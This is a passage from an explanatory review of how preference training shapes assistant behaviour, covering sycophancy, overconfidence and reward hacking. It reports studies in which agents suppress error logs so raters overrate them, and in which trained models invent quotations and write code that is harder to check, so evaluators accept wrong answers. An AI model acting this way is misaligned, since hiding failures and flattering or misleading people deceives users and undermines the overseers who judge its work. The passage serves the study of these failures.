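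This bias favours whatever the user seems to believe, whichever side of a debate that is. Balancing the training data between the two sides would not remove it, because annotators could still reward agreement with users on both. They might do this because agreement feels supportive or spares the user embarrassment, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions.

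### Do reward models favour agreement in practice?

To find out how common such a tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took questions from existing tests of factual knowledge and added a mistaken hint from the user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user questions the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers from a model told to support the user and 64 from the model told to put accuracy first. They scored the answers with three public reward models, which had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters and had learned from human comparisons.

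Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user questioned the assistant's first answer. The reward models scored corrective answers higher on most prompts, so optimising against them should make an assistant less sycophantic.

The next test used best-of-N selection on answers that a different model wrote without instructions to agree or correct. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic where the measured tilt favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This is evidence that a simple average, measured on one model's answers, can predict what selection does to another's, and that rare extreme scores do not usually spoil the prediction. It is not a test of the covariance theorem itself, which is a mathematical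 identity and so can't be refuted by experiment.

A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users more often than its predecessor. Shapira and colleagues did not train that version themselves, so its reward may not have had the bias they measured, and the result supports their account only weakly.

The measured preference for agreement may also partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user probably made answers more encouraging and assertive, and the experimenters did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the apparent reward for agreement could have been for warmth or confidence. This hardly affects the wider hypothesis, since warmth and confidence might also weaken scrutiny, but it leaves open which of these traits the reward models score highly. The reward models are also small by commercial standards.

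The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the exact optimum, and real training has neither. The reweighting result holds for scores from any source, including the AI judges that have replaced many annotators. But the 30 to 40 per cent figure doesn't carry over to those judges, because Shapira and colleagues excluded reward models that learned from AI feedback.

### When raters see only part of the work

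Feedback can also go wrong when raters have no bias towards agreement, because an assistant may do much of its work out of sight.

ChatGPT users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it reads. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out the effects of training on such feedback.

In their model, the rater sees only traces of what happened, such as a log file. She forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer the work she expects to be better. (Their β measures how consistently she does so, not optimisation pressure.) Standard training treats her choices as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore selects the behaviour that looks best to her on average, whether or not it is best.

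One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software. It has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the user, and can now try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the graphics card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

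When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely, and that the installation works half the time:

| What the agent does next | Real value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

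A visible failure totals −4. A hidden failure is actually worth −5, but the rater values the silent log at −2, halfway between −5 and the 1 point for stopping. Training therefore selects the agent that hides its errors. With these numbers, hiding scores higher unless the rater is more than 83 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, though their definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. A behaviour's overestimation error is the average amount by which the rater overrates the work, counting zero when she doesn't overrate it. The behaviour that training selects shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the behaviour that is really best, it looks better to the rater and has a higher overestimation error.

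A model shows overjustification if its behaviour is worse than the best behaviour and has a lower underestimation error, meaning the rater is less likely to underrate the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the two have no time left to plan what comes next.

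Their theorem assumes that the same events always leave the same traces, along with the account of the rater and of training given above. Suppose that the behaviour training selects is not really the best, and that the best would not look best to the rater. Then the selected behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on a simple identity:

apparent value = real value + overestimation error − underestimation error

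The selected behaviour looks better to the rater than the best behaviour but is worse, so the rater must overrate it more, or underrate it less, than the best one. This result also applies to direct preference optimisation.

The other example shows overjustification. An agent has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success earns 5 points and failure loses 1. By default, the log records only failures. The agent can choose a verbose log that also records success, but this annoys the user, which subtracts a point when the installation works. If the chance of success is again one half, the default installation is really worth 2 points on average and the verbose one 1.5.

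Suppose the rater is suspicious and thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that a silent log means success. The default installation then looks worth −0.25, because she gives little credit for its silent successes, and training selects the verbose log. If she is trusting and puts the chance at 90 per cent, the silent log looks worth 4.5 points, and training selects an agent that skips NumPy. With these numbers, training would not select the default installation at any level of trust, because skipping NumPy leaves the same silent log as a success without the risk of a visible failure.

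Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training an agent on the choices of simulated raters. The agent's behaviour switched where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and in all but four of the settings they tried in the NumPy example. Both examples are tiny artificial problems, and real raters don't calculate expected values over everything that might have happened.

They also gave the training procedure information about what the rater could see and what she believed. This produced the best behaviour in three of four cases. It failed in the case shown in the table because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices can't show how much she values one outcome over the other.

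An assistant's written answer is also an incomplete record of its work. Training could therefore favour answers that leave out a failed search or a conflicting source, or that include steps and references the reader doesn't need. This is a prediction based on Lang and colleagues' result, as they did not test such answers.

### Goodhart's law

Both accounts are examples of Goodhart's law, the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975. In preference training, developers want good answers and use the reward to measure them.

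An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a useful measure can fail. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. Two are common, appearing 49 per cent of the time each, and have a real quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2 per cent of the time and has a real quality of 0.4, but a superficial feature earns it extra reward. The reward model scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it puts the two common answers in the right order but ranks the rare bad one just ahead of both.

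With these numbers, the reweighting formula shows that optimisation first raises average quality and then lowers it. At β = 20, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.86 because training shifts probability from the mediocre common answer to the good one. At β = 300, the rare answer gets most of the probability, and average quality falls to 0.43. The average score rises from 0.55 to 0.61 and then to 0.64, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

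Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar decline in experiments described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Optimising a model against an imperfect reward model could eventually lower its rating from a stronger reward model used as the standard. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) offers an explanation. Early in training, a high score usually goes with real quality. Later, the model reaches unfamiliar kinds of answer, whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

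According to results that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews, the effect of further optimisation depends on whether extreme scores come mostly from exceptional quality or from exceptional errors in the measure. If large errors are rarer than exceptional quality, more optimisation keeps helping. As large errors become relatively more common, more optimisation first stops helping and then makes things worse.

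In an extreme case, the reward has almost no connection with quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded a legal reasoning model for surface features of its answers, all of which shifted in the rewarded direction. Over the second half of training, the reward averaged 1.02, while a separate measure of true reward averaged 0.03. The experimenters chose a reward that could rise without any gain in correctness, so the result shows how readily training can change an answer's surface but is little evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail so completely.

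In Shapira and colleagues' account, the measure fails because annotators may see everything relevant and still prefer the answer that agrees with them, whereas in Lang and colleagues' account, raters want the work to be good but lack the information to judge it. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would solve neither problem, because even a reward model that fit them perfectly would reproduce the preference or the mistake.

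The two causes can be hard to separate. An annotator who prefers the reply recommending antibiotics may like its supportive tone, or may not know that antibiotics don't work on colds. Developers could find out by giving annotators the medical facts and asking them to choose again. If they still prefer the reply that agrees with the user, the cause is what they value, so better information won't fix it.

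Both theories describe the people who give feedback during training, but not the person who later reads the answer and decides whether to check it. Lang and colleagues come closest by letting their rater be more or less suspicious of a silent log, but her suspicion is fixed and affects only what training selects. The theories can therefore explain why an assistant agrees with 40 per cent of false beliefs instead of 20 per cent. How much harm that does depends on whether users treat its agreement as confirmation, which neither theory addresses.

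## Which traits come from training for approval, and which were there before?

The reweighting formula implies that preference training strengthens a trait only if the model's answers before that training vary in how much they show the trait, and the answers that show more of it tend to score higher. If either condition fails, the trait must have come from somewhere else.

Researchers can check whether a trait came from something other than training for approval, because a few developers publish copies of a model, known as checkpoints, from each stage of its training. The checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning is especially informative. At that stage the model learns to imitate example answers and nobody rates its own, so a trait that first appears there came from the examples.

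### Fluency

Fluency comes largely from pretraining, because most of the text that a base model learns to predict is grammatical. But base models don't reliably reply to what a user writes. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested base models alongside the assistants built from them, and had to discard outputs in which a model had started generating new questions.

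Later training directs the model's existing ability to write fluently towards the user's question. It probably also makes whole answers better organised, but it can't make individual sentences much more fluent, because their fluency hardly varies.

That limits how much of the drop in scrutiny training for usefulness can explain. If people check less mainly because the prose is easy to read, a model that no annotator had rated would cause the same problem once someone got it to answer questions, and better annotators wouldn't help. Training for usefulness would contribute mainly by getting an already fluent model to answer people's questions.

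### Length and format

A base model has no fixed length or layout for its answers because it continues a text in the style that text already has, whether it is a quiz or an essay. Preference training can therefore select from many different lengths and layouts.

An experiment by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, suggests that a correction can score much better when it explains the mistake. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and had a model write a persuasive paragraph supporting each. They then scored replies with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The false paragraph scored higher than a curt correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95 per cent of the time. But a paragraph explaining the mistake usually scored higher than the false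 one.

Being right was not enough to earn a high score, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. The false paragraphs were persuasive as well as long, and a curt correction gives the user no reason to accept it. Someone might also reasonably prefer a longer answer for the information it contains.

Analysts can estimate the effect of length on people's votes by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

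log-odds that people prefer A = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + γ × (length of A − length of B)

If voters didn't care about length, γ would be zero. Suppose instead that γ is 0.3 and that one model wins 60 per cent of votes with answers one unit longer than its rival's. Its log-odds of winning are 0.41. Subtracting 0.3 for length leaves 0.11, so most of the model's lead came from its longer answers, and it would win 53 per cent of votes if both models' answers were the same length.

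Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Since 2024 its operators have published rankings that adjust for length and formatting. The adjustment applies equally to padding and useful detail, so it also lowers the scores of models whose longer answers are better.

### Confidence

A model can show confidence through the probability it assigns to an answer or through the words it uses, and training may affect the two differently. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints and recorded the probability that each assigned to every option. Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, made the models firmer, widening the favoured option's lead over the others.

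Earlier studies that Yao and colleagues cite, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, also found that post-training concentrates probability on fewer answers. OpenAI's calibration curves show that the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and that the match was worse after post-training.

This change can happen even if no rater prefers confident answers. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70 per cent, and such answers are right 70 per cent of the time. If the reward model scores the top answer one point higher than the alternatives, the reweighting formula with β = 2 raises its probability to about 95 per cent. The same answer is still right only 70 per cent of the time, so the model is now overconfident by about 25 percentage points.

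Most users never see these probabilities and have to rely on the wording. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues asked assistants questions and then challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its answer 32 per cent of the time, but its average stated confidence was 98.9 per cent both before and after the challenge. Two different answers to the same question can't normally both be right, so at most 84 per cent of its first and second answers combined can have been correct. Claude 1.3 changed 86 per cent of its answers, so at most 57 per cent of its combined answers can have been correct, yet its average stated confidence fell only from 90.6 to 85.3 per cent.

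Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. In 2025 Ulmer and colleagues found calibration errors of up to 44 per cent in tests of five commercial models. They also found that the models' expressions of uncertainty depended heavily on the subject and the conversation, and that people's use of such expressions varies with the type of text. Some of an assistant's hedging habits may therefore come from its pretraining text.

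### What annotators reward

To find out which traits annotators favour, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 judged which answer in each pair had more of each of 23 traits. They then fitted annotators' choices with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a trait, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The matching α measures how much annotators reward that trait when the other traits are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores split into separate traits. It predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

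Annotators favoured authoritative, assertive answers, and in some versions of the analysis this trait predicted their choices better than agreement with the user did. Truthfulness was another of the 23 traits, so the preference held among answers that GPT-4 rated equally truthful. But GPT-4 will have missed some errors, so if assertive answers were more often correct in ways its ratings missed, annotators may partly have been rewarding accuracy.

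Kalai and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation for overconfidence. They argue that tests with no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and the test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Guessing scores 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores none. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would lose 0.4 points on average and the model would do better to say "I don't know". Training with checkable rewards creates the same incentive to guess wherever a program rewards only correct answers, even though no person's approval is involved.

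This explains why an assistant might rarely decline to answer. It explains less well why the assistant leaves out hedges, because a test that grades only the answer gives "probably 1912" as much credit as "1912". Annotators' preference for assertive wording could explain the missing hedges, and both causes may be at work.

### Do raters reward agreement?

In the same analysis, matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of annotators' choices. No single trait had a large effect. The strongest raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50 to about 56 per cent, a score difference of 0.24. By the reweighting formula, a difference of that size would raise a 20 per cent rate of agreement with a false belief to 29 per cent at β = 2 and 74 per cent at β = 10.

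Users are often right, and when they are, an annotator who prefers agreement is rewarding a correct answer. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore assessed both whether the answer agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The language model that did the grading matched the majority human label on 92 per cent of 299 test items.

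The audit covered HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment (judgements from annotators in five countries). The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
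| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference in HH-RLHF appears where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the case that Sharma and colleagues made from the same data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if users are mostly right in the training examples, a reward model may still learn that agreement earns approval and reward it where users are wrong.

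Chatbot Arena voters show a large preference for answers that agree with invalid claims about morals or relationships. They judge answers to their own questions, whereas the HH-RLHF annotators were hired to act as users. This fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues that people may reward agreement most when they rate answers to their own questions. But the datasets also differ in the questions and models they cover, so the comparison can't isolate this effect.

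Sharma and colleagues also showed crowdworkers two paragraphs for each of the 266 misconceptions, the persuasive false one and one explaining the mistake, with five people judging each pair. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model scored the false paragraph higher 45 per cent of the time.

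The false paragraphs were very different from ordinary flattery. The prompt told the model that its goal was "to deceive and fool humans", and the researchers used another reward model to pick the best of 4,096 drafts. The crowdworkers weren't the people who held the mistaken beliefs, and they were told not to look anything up. The experiment therefore shows that raters can struggle to reward truth over a well-argued falsehood, but it provides little evidence about how much people like hearing their own views repeated.

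AI judges can introduce a preference for agreement even when no human annotator chooses between answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained a small Llama model using criteria that promoted each of 20 values and, separately, criteria that promoted its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases when the criteria promoted the value and 36.9 per cent when they promoted the opposite. Promoting the value led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, and the gap grew during training. But the researchers had picked values likely to favour agreement, and when they chose values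 at random, some increased it and others reduced it. The experiment shows one way training can introduce sycophancy, but it doesn't indicate how large the effect is in commercial models.

### Where does agreement first appear?

Early tests of base models gave conflicting results. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only some models that had been trained further clearly agreed with the user. The two sets of models were trained on different text, so both results could be correct.

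Imitation training can also make a model agree with users more, even when no one rates its answers. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that Flan-PaLM-8B, a model trained to follow instructions, repeated users' opinions 26 per cent more often than its base model.

More recent studies follow the same model through every stage. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, open models with between three and eight billion parameters. One test argued against correct answers on mathematics and medicine, with rebuttals that grew more elaborate and eventually cited sources. Another described a user's views and asked the model to take a side. The third presented requests for advice and personal dilemmas, and measured how often the model validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise. Averaging the three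 models' scores on each test gives these percentages:

| Behaviour | Base model | After imitation | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Validates or spares the user | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Most of the increase in siding with users and validating them came from training models to imitate demonstrations. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, and that developers should also look at the text and demonstrations they train on.

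Yang and colleagues supported this by examining the models' internal activity. They compared activity on pairs of answers that differed only in whether the final letter agreed with the user, and found a direction in that activity associated with sycophancy. Adding or subtracting this direction changed the models' behaviour. On average, the demonstrations activated it about as strongly as the preference data did, but there were far more demonstrations, and the datasets that activated it most were all demonstrations. The researchers acknowledge that strong activation doesn't prove that a dataset caused the behaviour.

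Their result doesn't fully rule out human approval as a cause. Developers often use existing assistants to write demonstrations, and if those assistants learned to please raters, a new model may pick up the habit by imitating them. The comparison also counts only one stage as preference training. Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose another 11.7 points in the final stage, where a language model judged its responses in general chat. Some of that increase could also come from training for approval, in this case a model's approval.

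Blank and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the same Olmo 3 model. In their test, its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after preference training. Yang and colleagues also found increases at that stage on all three of their tests, but none exceeded four points. Before preference training, the model already abandoned 60.5 per cent of correct answers when given Yang and colleagues' elaborate rebuttals. A plain objection might have left more room for an increase.

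The increase in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found doesn't seem to come mainly from anyone's preference for agreement. Olmo 3 became more sycophantic when trained only on the pairs that favoured a large model's answer over a small model's than when trained on the full set. Training only on the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged produced less than half the effect of the full set. The ratio between the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers predicted how sycophantic the trained model would be. Preference training can apparently pass on a difference between two existing models even when nobody has asked which answer is more agreeable.

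### Weighing a claim and giving way to an objection

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from measuring different things. A model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs the lead that its own answer had. Yao and colleagues measure this lead, which they call the gap, as follows:

gap = log(probability of the model's answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

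The push is the amount by which a suggestion reduces the gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60 per cent and the suggested one 20 per cent. The gap is 1.1, so a push of 1.5 changes the answer. If post-training moves the probabilities to 90 and 2 per cent, the gap becomes 3.8 and the same push no longer changes the answer. The model looks more independent, although the user's suggestion reduces the gap by as much as before.

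Yao and colleagues separated push from gap and found that every base model gave weight to a claim in the question. A professor's claim moved the base models more than one from an unreliable source, and later versions ranked the sources in the same order. This deference may begin very early. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that followed Olmo 2 through pretraining and found that suggested answers began to affect the model within a few billion tokens.

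The woman with the cold put her claim in the question, and the assistant's tendency to lean toward such a claim could partly predate its training for approval. That tendency can be reasonable, because in text that people write, a proposed answer is evidence about which answer is right, and an expert's proposal is usually better evidence than a stranger's. A base model that learns this is predicting text well, but as an assistant it may give too much weight to a user who is only guessing.

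Giving way during a conversation showed the opposite pattern. When the user objected without offering a reason or another answer, base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even among answers held with similar firmness. When the user suggested a different answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. If they had been treating the objection as evidence, they should have given up firmly held answers less often.

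This seems to conflict with the high rates that Yang and colleagues found in base models. But their rebuttals contained arguments and citations, so a model could yield to those claims without having learned to give way to displeasure. Yao and colleagues also cite a study in which small base models abandoned about half their answers after a challenge that included no argument. Researchers haven't agreed on how to hold a conversation with a model that hasn't learned to converse, and results for base models may depend on the format they choose.

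Agreement can also come from what an assistant knows about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short description of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The profiles and questions were artificial, so these figures don't measure how often assistants agree inappropriately in real use.

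### Preference training can also make answers more truthful

Sharma and colleagues found that annotators favoured truthful answers as well as agreeable ones, so preference training can make a model more truthful as well as more agreeable. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 and gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

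Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' misattributions and to adjust its feedback to what they said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, and a reward model that strongly penalised it should have trained it out.

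When researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored, selecting answers by the new scores produced less sycophancy than selecting by the ordinary ones. The reward model could evidently favour truth more when the user asked for it, but by default it gave more weight to other qualities.

### Traits by origin

The table separates agreement into behaviours that seem to have different origins.

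| Trait | Before preference training | Do raters or reward models favour it? | Effect of preference training | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Largely present in the base model | Little variation left to reward | Probably small for single sentences | Strong on origin, indirect on the rest |
| Length and format | Varies with the text being continued | Fuller answers do better, partly for good reasons | Can increase if rewarded | Moderate; style and content are hard to separate |
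| Confidence in probabilities | Base model can be well calibrated | Doesn't require a taste for confidence | Post-training increases it, but the stage responsible is less clear | Fairly strong for post-training as a whole |
| Confident wording | Probably learned partly from text | Annotators favour assertiveness | Plausible increase; tests that reward guessing may also contribute | Moderate on preference, weak on cause |
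| Deference to a claim in the question | Present in every base model Yao and colleagues tested | Modest preference for agreement, often where users are right | Varies by model and test | Strong on early origin |
| Siding with and validating users | Partly in the base model, with a large rise during imitation | Depends on the raters and the claim | Often small in open models | Moderate; demonstrations may carry earlier preferences |
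| Giving way to a bare objection | Largely absent in Yao and colleagues' base models | Little direct evidence | More than doubled in Blank and colleagues' test of Olmo 3 | Moderate, with conflicting results for base models |

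## Does training for approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Even if training makes an assistant more assertive and agreeable, readers may still catch its mistakes as often as before. Testing this requires showing people wrong answers from the same model before and after preference training and counting how many they accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found that people accepted far more of the wrong answers after training. A later audit of their code found faults that may have produced much of the effect, so how to interpret the result depends on the details of how the models learned.

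### Judging answers against the clock

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 15 minutes' reading. Several people with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question, and the wrong option was the most popular of the wrong answers. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34.

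Both models had seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Each first learned to imitate good examples, then went through reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried a task-specific reward model, which predicted people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, and a general one, which learned from Chatbot Arena votes.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how people checked code. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so training rewarded a program for passing the problem's two easiest tests. Passing those tests had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness. The correlation between one person's verdicts and another's was only 0.63.

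The evaluators had good reasons to be careful. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each argument, with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, ten computing or electronic engineering students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues had already dismissed applicants who did badly in a trial round, including those who blindly agreed with the model. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and none of them judged the same question twice.

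The results in the table are percentages, except the change in approval, which is in percentage points. The evaluator false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Evaluator false positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
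| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Training barely improved correctness on either task, but evaluators accepted more wrong answers as correct. This false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for question answering with the task-specific reward, 23.5 with the general reward, and 18.3 for programming. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the trained model failing on different questions.

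In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, with an error rate of 58.5 per cent. If about half of the model's answers were right, the evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, so their approval had become slight evidence that an answer was wrong. With the general reward, the error rate was 48.2 per cent, so approval was almost no evidence either way.

Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained model's output. The experiment therefore shows a change in both the model and human judgement, which few studies in this field do.

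But the study doesn't show people checking less. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, so their time is little evidence of how hard they looked. Maynard's hypothesis is that an assistant's manner leads people to relax their scrutiny, whereas these evaluators kept checking but missed errors more often. The harm to someone who acts on the answer would be the same, but the remedy might differ, because urging people to be more careful wouldn't help those who are already careful.

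### What made the wrong answers convincing

Wen and colleagues compared the answers with the reasons evaluators gave for their verdicts. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. The early inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and people noticed, but the later ones looked like research. On a question about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with made-up quotations about economic studies, with researchers' names and dollar amounts. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics.

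The trained model also picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even someone who looked them up. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the earlier version, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. That mistake is easy to spot without knowing anything about the passage. The trained model also made subtler errors of causal reasoning than the earlier version, whose errors were obvious.

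Training changed the programs in ways that made their faults harder for evaluators to find. Evaluators often looked first for code that would crash on unusual input, such as a list index that runs past the end of the list, and the trained model wrote less such code. It also split its programs into fewer functions and used more complicated loops. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic wrote tests instead, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. In one case, the evaluator's first test exposed an error in the earlier version's program, which passed 58.3 per cent of the problem's full set of tests. The evaluator approved the trained model's program, which passed 26.8 per cent.

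These tactics made the answers look competent when people checked them, and made the programs harder to check. They have little to do with warmth or flattery. Wen and colleagues hadn't asked for this behaviour, which they call unintended sophistry. They also tried a method for detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. Methods that look for signs of deceit may therefore miss such answers.

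As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for real correctness instead of apparent correctness. Correctness then improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. On reading questions, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the arguments remained unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This supports the view that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the original rise, though it doesn't show how common such a flaw is.

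### The audit

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally meant to extend this work. When they ran the published code on the reading questions with the general reward model, they reproduced the original pattern of reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A in some runs and B in others, which it would not do if it were using the passage to choose its answers. Even before reinforcement learning, the published model chose B for 88.5 per cent of questions.

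This was apparently because it had received very little of the passage. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one had enough information to answer the question. It judged that 88.6 per cent of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4 per cent in the validation set did not. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it picked the right answer at least 92 per cent of the time when given the full story.

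The reward model had even less information, because it received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. It could reward an argument for being coherent and well supported, but it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

The reweighting formula shows what to expect from such a judge. Suppose that the model is guessing, so half of its answers are right, and that 30 per cent of its arguments are convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. If a convincing argument scores one point higher, training with β = 2 raises the share of convincing arguments to 76 per cent among right and wrong answers alike:

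0.3 × 7.39 / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.76

Accuracy stays at 50 per cent. Wen and colleagues reported roughly this pattern, and it requires only a model that can't determine the answer and a judge that can't check it.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the experiment. They gave both models the full story, which was too long for Llama 2, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before it answered, and instructed the reward model to treat quotations that didn't match the story as unreliable. With these changes, the same type of training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. Under the original code, accuracy had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

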